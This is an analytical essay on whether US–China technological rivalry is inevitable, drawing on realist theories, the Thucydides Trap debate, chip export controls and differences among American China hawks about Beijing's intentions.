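# Whether US–China technological rivalry is inevitable, and how China hawks differ over Beijing's intentions

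## The question and the terms it needs

The United States and China have the two largest economies and build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Until about 2017, American governments mostly followed a policy called engagement, which expanded trade and contact with China. Since then they have treated China as their main long-term rival, and since 2018 they have tightened the rules on selling it advanced computer chips. China's government had already set a goal in 2014 of building a world-leading chip industry by 2030, covering every stage of production, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress.

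Scholars disagree about whether the technological rivalry between the US and China was inevitable. Some trace it to the structure of world politics, others to decisions that leaders could have made differently. China hawks, the Americans who favour a hard line against China, also disagree about what Beijing wants. "Beijing" here means the top leaders of the Chinese Communist Party, above all Xi Jinping. The two disputes are connected, because anyone who thinks Beijing will seek dominance whatever Washington does has little reason to look for an accommodation.

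At a summit in May 2026, Xi also asked President Trump whether their countries could overcome the "Thucydides Trap", the danger of war between a rising power and an established one (CNA, *Xi's 'Thucydides' Trap' warning during summit with Trump revives debate*). In Washington that September, Xi said that the trap "can be overcome". Wang (2026), in *How US and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides Trap*, thought this might be the most consequential sentence of the visit.

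### What "rivalry" can mean

Rivalry in its mildest sense is competition for technological advantage. Each country pays for research, trains engineers and tries to sell the better product, and neither has to damage the other to do so. Rivalry becomes hostile, though still short of war, when a government also tries to hold the other country back, for instance by refusing to sell it machines or by cutting off its raw materials.

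American chip policy mixes competition with hostile rivalry. The Congressional Research Service says the policy aims to keep the American lead and to slow China's development of competing capabilities. A subsidy for a chip factory in Arizona helps only to keep the lead, while a ban on selling equipment to a factory in Shanghai is meant to slow China down. Chinese policy is also mixed. Beijing funds its own industry and restricts foreign firms' access to the Chinese market as Chinese firms catch up.

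An argument that competition is inevitable does not show that hostile rivalry or war is. Two large countries full of engineers will both want the best AI, but it does not follow that either must sabotage the other, still less that they must fight. In *Mapping the China Debate*, Sitaraman (2020) asks people who fear a slide into war why a contest largely about economic power and leading technologies should end in armed conflict. One could reply that these technologies have military uses, so a commercial lead is partly a military one. That is a good reason to expect hostile rivalry, but not enough to expect war.

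Hostile rivalry can also rise and fall. In April 2025 the United States put tariffs of 125 percent on Chinese goods, and China responded with tariffs of its own and limits on exports of rare earths, metals that many electronic products need. By the end of October the two governments had a truce (Scobell and He, 2026, *Why Getting China Half Right Risks Getting It All Wrong*).

### How much "inevitable" claims

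The strictest claim is that rivalry will come whatever leaders do. Offensive realism, the theory that states seek as much power as they can because nobody protects them, comes closest to this claim. John Mearsheimer is the theory's best-known advocate. RAND's *Shaping China's Ambitions* (2022) attributes to him the view that China's ambitions must take a militarily aggressive form, and disputes that view. If leaders stepped back from rivalry for a long period while power kept shifting towards China, that would count heavily against the strictest claim.

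A more modest claim is that strong pressures make rivalry likely but choices can alter the outcome. Graham Allison, the Harvard political scientist who popularised the Thucydides Trap, told CNA that a rapid rise like China's typically ends in a catastrophic war. In The Straits Times' *Trump and Xi are seeking to escape Thucydides' Trap*, he said that the two presidents were seriously looking for a way out. The statements are compatible because "typically" allows exceptions. But such a claim is hard to test, because it fits both a peaceful decade and a war, and history offers few comparable cases for estimating the odds.

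Rivalry may instead be likely only while certain beliefs or a certain regime last. Scobell and He think that Chinese leaders act largely out of fear that the United States means to break up their country and end party rule. Much of the public seems to share the suspicion. In a 2024 Tsinghua University survey, 87.5 percent of Chinese respondents said that the American goal was to contain China's development. If fear is the cause, rivalry should ease as the fear fades. A hawk who blames Communist Party rule makes the same kind of claim about the regime. These claims may be less hopeful than they sound, because a belief that most of a population holds, or a party that has ruled since 1949, will probably outlast any one American president.

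The same person can think that technological competition is certain, hostile rivalry is likely and war is avoidable. So we learn little from the claim that "conflict is inevitable" until the speaker says which kind of conflict they mean and how certain they think it is.

### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to be safer make another state less safe, so two governments can become hostile rivals even though neither wants to attack. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrates this with navies. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but that fleet could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies. When Germany started building a powerful navy before the First World War, the British saw it as an offensive weapon. They argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain,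 while a British victory at sea would bring British forces no closer to Berlin. Jervis calls this argument half correct. The German navy was a weapon against Britain, but the Germans knew that their colonies and trade were at the mercy of the British navy.

The fear of being the only one to show restraint drives the dilemma. Jervis ranks the outcomes for a state that prefers peace. The best is for both sides to disarm, the second is to be armed while the other is not, the third is an arms race, and the worst is to be disarmed while the other is armed. A government that doubts the other's restraint will arm to avoid the worst outcome, and arming gives the other grounds for the same doubt.

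The security dilemma is more severe when the worst case would be more damaging. A state that can survive being cheated can wait for clear evidence. Jervis gives the example of the American dispute over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of the programme thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates expected catastrophe if the Soviets got the bomb first. Both camps disagreed even though they faced the same lack of a world government, so the security dilemma supports the claim that the pressures are strong much better than the claim that leaders' choices make no difference.

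Chip controls partly fit the pattern. American officials justify them by pointing to Chinese policies that turn commercial technology to military use. A Chinese government white paper of May 2025, which Scobell and He quote, lists "technology wars" among the threats to China's security. But the concept applies only if both governments mainly intend to keep themselves safe. If one of them wants to dominate its neighbours, the other is right to be alarmed, and offering reassurance may do harm.

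### Intentions, capabilities and revisionism

A capability is what a state can do, and an intention is what its government plans or wants to do. The difference matters most over Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. China has put more missiles, aircraft and ships near the island, and American assessments often presume that it is preparing a full-scale invasion, with 2027 the most commonly cited date. Scobell and He object that the deployments show that China's forces have improved but reveal little about how Beijing plans to use them. They think Beijing wants to wear Taiwan down through pressure short of war, and that seizing it by force is Beijing's least preferred option.

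The same ships are consistent with either account of Beijing's intentions. Scobell and He rely a good deal on official documents and speeches, but a government planning an attack would also have reason to talk of peace. They know this and advise comparing what Beijing tells foreigners with what it tells its own officials, which helps but is far from conclusive.

Oriana Skylar Mastro, a Stanford scholar whose work APARC's *Problems with Revisionism* summarises, divides intentions into the results a government wants and the methods it prefers. Mastro thinks that outsiders can know a great deal about current intentions but less about future ones, because governments have yet to form them. Jervis had similarly argued that no leadership can bind its successors. The best reason to watch capabilities is probably that a government can change its plans much faster than it can build a fleet. But Scobell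 and He warn that each government now assumes the worst about the other's strength, and that policies based on that assumption could produce the outcome both fear.

Writers on intentions often sort countries into revisionist powers, which want to change the international order or its borders in major ways, and status quo powers, which do not. A revisionist power need not be aggressive. Mastro gives the example of the United States after the Second World War, which was revisionist in that it set up a network of new international institutions. Status quo powers can also be aggressive. Jervis describes how Austria claimed a right to interfere in the affairs of the Italian states after the Napoleonic Wars because it wanted to preserve the existing order. A country can also be revisionist on one issue and not on another. Mastro finds that in international institutions China seeks different results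 but mostly by accepted methods. In the South China Sea it wants more control, which would hurt American interests even if China never used force.

### What the word "hawk" hides

A China hawk thinks that China poses a serious threat and favours a hard line against it. A dove worries more about the dangers of an adversarial relationship. Someone can criticise Beijing harshly without being a hawk. In July 2019, about 100 American experts signed an open letter disputing the description of China as an existential threat. Ali Wyne noted in RAND's *Beyond Hawks and Doves* (2019) that many of them were persistent critics of Chinese repression and of China's conduct at sea. It is also not always clear who counts as a hawk. In Defense Priorities' *Trump's second-term China policies are confusing 'hawks'—and Beijing* (2025), Lyle Goldstein denied that Trump is a true China hawk like Marco Rubio.

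Sitaraman distinguishes six kinds of hawk. Liberal hawks care most about human rights, traditional hawks about military and political power, and nationalist hawks see China in racial terms. The other three kinds focus on economic power. Leverage hawks want to gather allies and press China to give up practices such as intellectual property theft. Corporatist hawks want to protect large American technology companies as national champions. Resilience hawks want the United States to disentangle itself from China and invest at home.

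These groups can support the same rule for incompatible reasons. Leverage hawks might restrict technology transfers hoping to change China's behaviour, while resilience hawks would restrict them because they think that behaviour will not change, since they see the fusion of state and market as the central purpose of the Chinese system. *Knowing the PRC*, a Wilson Center paper on America's China specialists, likewise finds that talk of a "new consensus" in Washington hides wide disagreement about how large the threat is.

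Sitaraman's map sorts Americans mainly by their worries and proposed remedies. Asking each hawk four other questions helps to compare what they believe about Beijing.

1. How far do Beijing's aims reach? They might stop at Taiwan and other territory that China claims. They might extend to regional hegemony, meaning dominance over Asia so strong that no neighbour could resist, or to first place in the world.
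2. What drives the aims: power, ideology, fear for the regime, or economics? A concession that calms a frightened government may encourage an ambitious one.
3. How fast does Beijing mean to act? Someone who expects an invasion by 2027 wants weapons in Taiwan now. Someone who expects a contest of decades may care more about laboratories and factories.
4. Could the aims change, and would pressure, reassurance or a new regime change them?

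Scobell and He, who are milder than most hawks, answer all four. They think Beijing's aims centre on party rule and the territory it claims, and that fear for the regime drives these aims. China's leaders feel fairly secure for now but worry about the longer term, which is why they make so many multi-year plans. The aims could also grow. If Beijing controlled Taiwan, it would probably try to dominate the South and East China Seas next, and might look further into the Pacific. A hawk could accept all of this and still want a hard line, to keep Taiwan from becoming the first step in that expansion.

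### Chips and export licences

Chips matter here because modern AI depends on them. Training a model takes an enormous number of calculations, many of them at the same time, and graphics processing units (GPUs) do this kind of work far faster than ordinary processors. A handful of companies dominate the supply. Nvidia, an American firm, designs the leading AI chips but does not manufacture them. TSMC of Taiwan does that, as finanzen.at's *Not Nvidia. Not TSMC. This Equipment Maker Is the Real Bottleneck* (2026) explains, and TSMC in turn depends on the Dutch company ASML. ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and its most advanced model costs around $400 million, according to Mint's *AI's Biggest Boom Set To Face Major Reality Check?*

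Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, identify three points in this chain where China has trouble: making logic chips, which do the calculating; making memory chips; and packaging them together into a finished AI processor. They consider logic chips the hardest to replicate. Taiwan, the territory that Beijing most wants, is also important to this chain because the company that makes Nvidia's chips is based there.

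The American government controls exports through licences, following steps set out by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). An exporter finds the item's category on a control list, looks up the destination country, and checks who will receive the item and how they will use it. If a control applies and no exception does, the exporter must apply for a licence. The International Trade Administration's *US Export Licenses* puts the share of products that need no licence at 95 percent. Advanced chips are among the products that do need one because they are "dual-use", with both civilian and military applications. The law also covers foreign-made goods that contain more than a minimal amount of American content, which gives Washington a say over some sales by foreign companies.

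Much then depends on how officials review the applications. Until January 2026 BIS reviewed requests to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China under a "presumption of denial", which some lawyers describe as effectively a ban. On January 15 it began judging them case by case, provided that an independent laboratory in the United States tests the chips first, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains. Congress had not changed the underlying law. The controls also no longer concern only chips that cross a border. In November 2026 BIS (2026) issued a rule to stop buyers from evading them by using restricted chips remotely, through data centres in third countries.

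## Theories that a rising China must collide with the United States, 2001 to 2017

China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 with American support, and Washington hoped that trade would make the country freer and friendlier. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*, published the same year, John Mearsheimer instead predicted that China would aim to dominate Asia and that the United States would try to stop it, as DW recounts. His forecast did not depend on any view of the Communist Party or its leaders.

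### Offensive realism, premise by premise

Mearsheimer, in *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, which became the last chapter of the book's 2014 edition, starts from five assumptions.

1. No authority stands above states, so a state in trouble has nobody to call. Scholars call this condition anarchy.
2. Every state has some ability to attack others.
3. No state can be certain of another's intentions. They are inside leaders' heads, and nobody knows who will lead a country five years from now.
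4. States put survival ahead of their other goals.
5. States are reasonably good at planning for survival.

A government in this position is safest when it is much stronger than anyone who could reach it. Oceans make it too hard to conquer the whole world, so the practical aim is regional hegemony. A great power also tries to keep rivals from dominating their own regions, because a rival that faces no threat nearby is free to interfere elsewhere. The United States dominated the Western Hemisphere by about 1900 and then helped to stop Germany (twice), Japan and the Soviet Union from dominating Europe or Asia. Mearsheimer expects a rich China to try to dominate Asia and the United States to try to stop it.

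This argument does not depend on what Beijing wants. Mearsheimer (2021), in *The Inevitable Rivalry*, writes that the same pressure would move China's leaders "even if it were a democracy", and asks who can blame them.

The argument depends most on the third premise, that states cannot be certain of one another's intentions. Britain and France live under anarchy, each could destroy the other with nuclear weapons, and both want to survive, yet neither arms against the other. The obvious explanation is that each is confident of the other's intentions, though an offensive realist could answer that American protection keeps the peace in western Europe. If governments could be equally confident about rivals, the other four premises would give them little reason to compete.

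But the third premise is ambiguous. It may mean only that no government is ever completely certain of another's plans, which is surely true but does not oblige a state to seek all the power it can get. Or it may mean that governments know so little about each other that they must plan for the worst. This would support the conclusion, but it is a claim about how good governments' evidence about each other is, and many scholars reject it. The argument also needs an unlisted premise, that trying to dominate a region makes a state safer. Stephen Walt, another realist, disputes this.

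Mearsheimer's claim of inevitability is also conditional. He thought the cold war with China became inevitable "once China grew wealthy", and that Washington could have delayed that growth. It could have offered China harsher trade terms after 1990, kept it out of the World Trade Organization, and strictly controlled exports of advanced technology. In his view, China would still have risen, but later, and it would have been too weak to seek hegemony. By 2021 China had four times America's population and about 70 percent of its wealth. The Soviet Union at its height had slightly more people than the United States and almost 60 percent of its wealth. Mearsheimer thought that by then only a major crisis that halted China's growth could change the outcome.

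The theory has difficulty explaining the years of engagement, when for a quarter of a century the strongest state in the world helped its most likely challenger to grow. Mearsheimer blames liberal illusions and calls engagement perhaps the worst strategic blunder any country has made in recent history. But if illusions can override the pressures of anarchy for that long, leaders have considerable freedom to act against those pressures. The best defence of the theory is that the United States had no equal in those years and could make mistakes without much danger, and that it did change its policy once China came close to matching its power. Mearsheimer's forecast about Russia has done worse. In 2014 he listed it among the neighbours that would join the United States in containing China, but Russia has instead moved closer to Beijing.

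### Power transition theory

A.F.K. Organski had proposed a different theory in 1958, and tested it with Jacek Kugler in *The War Ledger* (1980). An H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable of reviews (2020) cites the book as early empirical work on the subject. Organski and Kugler thought that a large gap in power keeps the peace, because the dominant state has no need to fight and the others would lose. In their theory, war becomes likely when a challenger is close to parity with the dominant state and is also dissatisfied with the international order that state has built. A satisfied challenger can overtake the dominant state peacefully. Later users of the theory often define parity as 80 to 120 percent of the dominant state's power.

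Graham Allison's *The Thucydides Trap*, published by the Belfer Center, puts the Chinese economy in 2014 at 101 percent of the American one after adjusting for price differences, and at 60 percent at market exchange rates. Neither measure settles whether China has reached parity, because the first is probably better for judging how many soldiers a government can pay and the second for judging how much foreign machinery it can buy.

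Whether a state is dissatisfied depends on its intentions, so power transition theory can't be used to forecast China's behavior without first judging whether Beijing accepts the existing order. American analysts disagree about that. Steve Chan, whose book the roundtable reviews, thinks scholars too readily assume that rising powers are revisionist and established ones defend the status quo. Francis Beer and Chan repeat the point in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Is US War With China Inevitable?*, written after the May 2026 Beijing summit, and suggest that China may now be more committed to the existing order than the United States is under Trump.

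### The Thucydides Trap

Allison's version became far better known than either theory. *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth* (Hanania, 2021) reports a Google Scholar count of works that mention both China and the "Thucydides Trap". The count was at most seven a year between 1989 and 2012, and more than 500 in 2019.

The name comes from Thucydides, the Greek historian of the war between Athens and Sparta in the fifth century BC, who wrote that the rise of Athens, and the fear it caused in Sparta, made war inevitable. Allison takes from this that a rising power feels entitled to more say, while the ruling power grows afraid and resists. Under these conditions, a quarrel that would normally stay small can pull the two into a war that neither wanted. Athens and Sparta went to war after a conflict between two lesser cities, Corinth and Corcyra, and the great powers of 1914 did so after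 the murder of an archduke.

Allison's team at Harvard looked for every case since 1500 in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists sixteen, of which twelve ended in war. Allison concluded in a 2015 essay that, on the historical record, war between the United States and China was "more likely than not" but not inevitable. According to its publicity, the Belfer Center's 2017 book *Destined for War* aims to prevent the future rather than predict it.

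The four peaceful cases have little in common. Portugal and Spain divided the newly found lands by treaty in 1494, partly because the pope could excommunicate either king. Britain gave way to the United States around 1900 in disputes from Venezuela to Alaska, and got almost nothing in return, because it had more dangerous rivals nearer home. Nuclear weapons did much to prevent war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Germany after 1990 reassured Britain and France by keeping its army small and tying its economy to theirs. Nuclear weapons also deter the United States and China from war. The British example is less encouraging, because following it would require the United States to accept Chinese primacy in the western Pacific.

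### What twelve wars in sixteen cases can show

Twelve of sixteen is 75 percent, but sixteen is a small number. The Wilson interval is a standard way of showing how uncertain such a share is. With a share *p* in *n* cases and *z* = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, its limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1−*p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For *p* = 0.75 and *n* = 16, this gives about 0.70 ± 0.20. If the sixteen cases were a random sample of all such rivalries, the true rate of war could plausibly be anywhere from 51 to 90 percent.

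Allison's cases are far from a random sample, and they are not independent of one another. The Hapsburgs appear in three of them, and the Second World War counts twice, once for Germany and once for Japan. Several codings are also open to dispute. Allison's team writes that the Crimean War revealed Russia's "latent weakness", so perhaps Russia was never in a position to displace Britain or France. Portugal fought Castile from 1475 to 1479, but the team treats that war as an attempt to inherit the Castilian crown and codes the rivalry as peaceful. It also codes the Cold War as peaceful, despite the proxy wars in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan.

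| Coding | Wars | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allison's own | 12 of 16 | 75% | 51–90% |
| Crimean War left out, Second World War as one case | 10 of 14 | 71% | 45–88% |
| War of 1475–79 and Cold War proxy wars coded as war | 14 of 16 | 88% | 64–97% |
| Allison's 16 plus 14 candidate cases from the project's website | 19 of 30 | 63% | 46–78% |
| Only cases since about 1950, from both lists | 1 of 7 | 14% | 3–51% |

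The second and third rows come from judgements a reasonable historian could make, and they move the share in opposite directions. The last two use counts by Hanania, who found that only seven of the fourteen candidate cases ended in war. The period affects the share more than the coding of any single case does. Rivalries of the nuclear age have mostly stayed peaceful, although seven cases are too few to prove much.

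Hanania accepts that twelve wars in sixteen cases would be good evidence if the study were well designed, but he objects that Allison's team uses "rise" and "rule" as historians conventionally do, without saying how large or fast a shift in power must be to count. A replication study at New York University makes the same criticism, and adds that war is a poor outcome to measure because relations can be very bad without it. Hanania also objects that the comparison leaves out everything else that has changed since 1500, especially nuclear weapons.

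The most serious objection is that the list leaves out countries that overtook others quietly, because they never looked like threats. Hanania compares the method to picking the most aggressive men in a bar, counting how often they fight, and using the result to predict a fight between any two strong strangers. Beer and Chan point out that Germany, Japan and China have all overtaken Russia, Britain or France in recent decades without war.

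The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* answers the charge of selection bias by explaining that Allison's team tried to include every case instead of a sample. This works for describing the past, but it does not help with a seventeenth case, because a forecast has to assume that the new case resembles the old ones. A complete list of antagonists also does not show what turns two countries into antagonists. Allison replied "Agreed" to the complaint that the data set is too small for statistical laws, and said that the purpose was to explore a phenomenon. Hanania finds it hard to reconcile that modesty with the claim that war is more likely than not, and is probably right.

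Classicists also object that Thucydides' text contains no such trap. *There is no Thucydides Trap* (2017), a review from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, argues that Donald Kagan and Ernst Badian showed this long ago. The objection matters much more for the name than for the pattern, which could be real even if Thucydides never noticed it.

The modest claim that survives is that rapid shifts in power between rivals carry a risk of war well above zero. Most wars have other origins, though. Allison's team found that six of the 95 wars between states since 1816 in a standard data set met its criteria. The sixteen cases also provide no evidence about technological rivalry short of war, because any case without war counts as an escape, however hostile the two countries were.

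### The defensive realists' answer

Defensive realists accept anarchy and uncertainty but deny that these usually push states to seek all the power they can. Robert Jervis, whose account of the security dilemma shaped the debate, argued in 1978 that its severity depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether governments can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Where defence is easier, a state can protect itself without making its neighbour much less safe, so the pressure to compete falls.

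Glaser (2025), in *Retrench, Defend, Compete*, applies this reasoning to China. An ocean separates the two countries and each can answer an attack with nuclear weapons, so the United States should remain highly secure even as China grows. Glaser sees the danger in East Asia's territorial disputes, above all the one over Taiwan, and would end the American commitment to the island, according to the MIT Security Studies Program's *Charles L. Glaser's New Book* (2025). Mearsheimer agrees that a war would most likely start somewhere like Taiwan, but thinks it is easier to contemplate than war with the Soviet Union was, because a fight between ships and aircraft at sea could stay limited, or leaders might believe that it could.

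Glaser's remedy has drawbacks for technology as well as for the Taiwanese, since TSMC is based in Taiwan. It is also safer if Beijing's aims end at Taiwan. *Retrench, Defend, Compete*, a Cato Institute notice for a discussion of the book, observes that the whole debate depends on rarely stated judgements about whether China is mainly a revisionist or a status quo state. Glaser's theory began by explaining how structure eases competition, but it also needs a view of China's intentions.

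Walt (2025), in *Hedging on Hegemony*, addresses a gap in offensive realism by arguing that a Chinese bid to dominate Asia would probably fail and that Beijing would be unwise to try. In The International Security Podcast's *The Realist Debate over How to Respond to China* (2025), Walt reviewed earlier bids for regional dominance. France failed under Louis XIV and again under Napoleon, Germany failed twice, and Japan failed in the 1940s, in most cases catastrophically. Each attempt frightened other states into forming a stronger coalition, and nationalism has since made conquered peoples harder to rule.

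Only the United States succeeded in its bid for hegemony, and Walt thinks its luck would be hard to repeat. It was far from Europe, whose great powers were busy with one another. Disease and division weakened the Native American nations that resisted it. It also grew slowly, over a century or more, and worked to persuade European governments that it did not mean to overturn their order. China, by contrast, has strong neighbours that watch it closely. If states plan rationally for survival, as Mearsheimer assumes, a Chinese government that knew this history might decide against seeking hegemony.

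Walt relies on no more historical cases than Allison does, so his argument deserves the same caution. Five or six failures and one success are not enough to estimate the odds for a nuclear-armed China that proceeds by small steps. Walt said a sensible adviser would recommend small steps to Xi, although they might not work either. His argument also assumes that Asian governments will keep balancing against China with American help, and he warned in 2025 that American trade wars with those governments could undermine this. In May 2026, Walt wrote in *Chinese Hegemony Might Be Happening* (2026) that there had always been reasons to doubt Chinese hegemony "until now".

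Defensive realists are more hopeful about avoiding war than about avoiding rivalry. Hanania quotes Walt's view that China and the United States, as each other's greatest potential threat, will "inevitably eye each other warily" and go to considerable lengths to reduce the other's ability to do harm. The two schools of realism therefore both expect hostile rivalry, although they disagree about hegemony.

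### Whether a government can know another's intentions

If offensive realism rests on uncertainty about intentions, its strength depends heavily on how much governments can learn about them. Sebastian Rosato, an American political scientist, argues in *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021) that they can learn little. Governments rarely see direct evidence of a rival's plans, he argues, and indirect evidence, such as its ideology, weapons or past conduct, usually fits both a peaceful plan and an aggressive one. Signalling theorists reply that some actions are informative because an aggressive state would lose more by taking them than a peaceful one would. Andrew Kydd developed this argument in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005).

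Rosato and the signalling theorists disagree about how much a conciliatory act can reveal about a government's intentions. Suppose Washington thinks Beijing is equally likely to want mainly security or to want to dominate Asia, and Beijing then dismantles some of its missiles. If a security-seeking government would do this 80 percent of the time and a domineering one 20 percent, Washington's confidence that Beijing mainly wants security should rise from 50 to 80 percent. If a domineering government would do it 60 percent of the time in order to deceive, that confidence should rise only to 57 percent. Rosato in effect thinks nearly all real signals resemble the second case. Signalling theorists think governments can find some that resemble the first if they are willing to make the sacrifices those signals require.

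The confidence a government needs depends on the stakes. It might lower tariffs on 57 percent confidence but would want much more before withdrawing a fleet.

Both sides can cite historical cases. Neville Chamberlain believed Hitler was correcting the wrongs of the Versailles treaty and gave way at Munich in 1938. Germany had made the reverse mistake before the First World War, when it built a navy to win British respect and alarmed Britain instead. The best case for the optimists is Germany after 1990. The French ambassador there predicted a Europe "dominated by Germany", and Margaret Thatcher feared the same, but decades of military restraint and economic integration reassured both countries. Rosato's side can answer that American troops were in Europe to guarantee everyone's safety, so Britain and France did not have to rely on trust alone. Allison's team concedes that the American presence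 mattered.

The German case counts against the strong version of Mearsheimer's third premise, because governments did learn something about Germany's intentions from its conduct and acted on it. The case is less reassuring about China, because Germany was open to inspection by its allies and its press in a way that the Chinese Communist Party is not.

### Why a rivalry over power reaches technology

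Armies and economies are the main measures of power in all these theories, and technology matters because it strengthens both. Mearsheimer lists leadership in advanced technology, along with an ocean-going navy, among the things a powerful China would naturally want.

Many technologies, including AI chips, have both civilian and military uses, so a government cannot help a rival's industry without helping its army. Before 1914 French investors helped to pay for Russian railways, which could carry grain as well as soldiers. Germany's war plan assumed that Russia would need six weeks to mobilise, which would give Germany time to defeat France first. The new lines cut that time to two weeks, and some German generals began to argue for war before Russia grew stronger still.

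Rivals also care about who gains more. Suppose a sale of machinery would make the United States 30 billion dollars richer and China 50 billion. An economist who looks at absolute gains would tell both to go ahead. Mearsheimer holds that relative power is what ultimately matters, and on that view the sale would leave the United States 20 billion dollars worse off relative to China. This is a good reason to refuse trade that benefits both sides only to the extent that China's extra wealth becomes a threat. If Glaser is right that nuclear weapons and an ocean keep America secure, the United States can let China gain more from many deals and need only worry about technologies that could weaken its defences or its ability to retaliate.

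Beliefs affect this calculation too. In 1651, England's Parliament barred foreign ships from much of the country's trade to take business from the Dutch, and the two countries were at war within a year. Neither yet understood well that commerce could enrich both.

Fear that a shift will be permanent makes the pressure worse. A rising state can promise to behave well later, but no one can hold it to the promise once it is stronger. The state that is losing ground therefore has a reason to act while it still can. France went to war with Prussia in 1870 partly for this reason. In technology, the acute worry is that the leading country will use its advantage to pull further ahead, as some people think happens with AI. A government that believed this would restrict exports early, without waiting for proof of hostile intent. Mearsheimer thinks American export controls would have worked best in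 the 1990s and early 2000s, when Chinese firms mostly copied Western products. This implies that later controls could achieve less.

Restrictions can also bring on the conflict they are meant to prevent. The United States cut off Japan's oil in August 1941, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December. Dean Acheson, later secretary of state, recalled that Washington had foreseen Japanese anger but not how much Japan's leaders would risk to conquer Asia, which they saw as a matter of survival. The parallel with chips is loose, because a navy without oil stops within months, while a country without the best chips mostly grows more slowly and so has less reason to strike at once. But the United States misjudged Japan's intentions in 1941, and no measure of relative power could have corrected that error.

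These mechanisms make some technological rivalry between two wary great powers very likely, but they do not determine how much trade to refuse or in which goods. Under the same balance of power, one president could reasonably block only weapons parts, and another could reasonably block nearly everything that contains a processor.

### Xi's question and the hawks who rejected it

Xi raised the Thucydides Trap with Trump on 14 May 2026, in opening remarks at the Great Hall of the People in Beijing, and called for a new model for relations between great powers. According to the Harvard Kennedy School, where Allison teaches, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesperson reported the same day that Xi had also called Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries and warned that mishandling it could lead to "clashes and even conflicts". At the banquet that evening, Xi said that China's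 national rejuvenation and making America great again could go hand in hand (globalrealist, 2026, *Thucydides Returns*).

Xi had used the phrase before. In January 2014 he said that everyone needed to work together to avoid the trap. In Seattle in 2015 he denied that it existed, but added that great powers could create such traps for themselves by repeatedly miscalculating. In 2023 he told American senators that it was "not inevitable". Pekingnology's *Xi Jinping on the Thucydides Trap*, a 2024 newsletter post that collects these remarks, reads them as damage control by a government that fears the idea will mislead Americans. Its author disclosed working for a Beijing think tank that had just published a book of conversations with Allison.

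In *Why China Weaponized the Thucydides Trap* (2026), Jeff Smith and Allen Zhang of the conservative Heritage Foundation argue that Beijing rejected the phrase "Thucydides Trap" for years and then found it useful. In their view, the phrase confirms that China is the rising power and suggests that the frightened established power is to blame for any conflict. The 2014 remark weakens their claim that Beijing's attitude changed suddenly. Their reading of how Beijing uses the phrase now is more persuasive, since Xi paired a question about the two countries avoiding war together with a warning about what Washington must not do over Taiwan.

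Smith and Zhang also deny that power explains the rivalry. They point to India, which has a larger population than China, a higher growth rate and the world's fifth-largest defence budget, but has caused far less alarm. They conclude that a state's regime and conduct often matter at least as much as its power. They see American export controls as a response to predatory and coercive behaviour, and point out that Washington uses similar tools against Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, none of which threatens to overtake the United States.

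The comparison with India is limited evidence, because India's economy is still several times smaller than China's. Mearsheimer would say that nobody fears India because it is too weak to dominate Asia. Japan in the 1980s is a better test, since it was a rich democracy and a US ally that seemed to be catching up with the United States. Washington clashed with Japan over chips and put tariffs on Japanese electronics in 1987, but it never treated Japan as a military threat. This suggests that a shift in power can produce technological competition by itself, but that whether the competition turns hostile depends heavily on the rising country's regime and alliances.

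Miles Yu, who directs the China Center at the Hudson Institute, is harsher. In *The Folly of the Thucydides Trap*, Yu (2026) calls the idea "deterministic nonsense" that presents Beijing's aggression as historical destiny and relieves the party of responsibility for its choices. Yu traces its appeal for Xi to the Marxist doctrine that capitalism must fall and socialism must win. Yu also notes that Sparta, the established power, won the Peloponnesian War. The criticism doesn't apply to Allison, who never claimed that war was inevitable, but it would apply to anyone who took the title *Destined for War* literally.

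Hanania writes that other hawks, including H.R. McMaster and James Mattis, who served as national security adviser and defence secretary in Trump's first term, seized on the Trap to support their policies. He thinks it appeals to hawks because it skips the question of whether the United States should be China's rival at all. Yu, Smith and Zhang want that question answered, and they blame the Communist Party for the rivalry.

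Mearsheimer thinks rivalry is unavoidable and does not blame Beijing for it, while these hawks blame Beijing and think it could have acted otherwise. Both positions can support a ban on selling China advanced chips, but they differ over when the ban could end. For these hawks, a real change in Beijing's conduct would be a reason to lift it. Mearsheimer thinks a reformed, democratic China would be just as dangerous if it kept growing, so the ban would have to stay.

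## How both capitals came to expect rivalry, 2017 to 2020

Neither Mearsheimer's theory nor the hawks' case against the Communist Party explains why Washington changed course in 2017 and not ten years earlier. In December of that year, the Trump administration called China a "revisionist power" and a strategic competitor in its National Security Strategy (Zhao 2019, *Is a New Cold War Inevitable?*). In October 2018, Matt Pottinger, the senior director for Asia on the National Security Council, told guests at a Chinese embassy celebration in Washington that the administration had brought competition to the forefront of its China policy. In May 2020, officials wrote in the *United States Strategic Approach to the People's Republic of China* that policy since 1979 had rested largely on a hope that engagement would open up China's economy and politics.

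### The claim that China changed

The usual explanation is that Washington was responding to Beijing. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan announced in 2015, aimed to make Chinese firms leaders in advanced manufacturing. China built and fortified artificial islands in the South China Sea. It interned large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang, abolished the two-term limit on the presidency in March 2018, and imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in June 2020. David Shambaugh, a China scholar who once favoured engagement, argued in a 2025 book that the case for it disappeared as Xi's China became more illiberal at home and more revisionist abroad. Sergeant (2025), in *Book Review*, notes that the book's account of souring relations mirrors Shambaugh's own experience with China.

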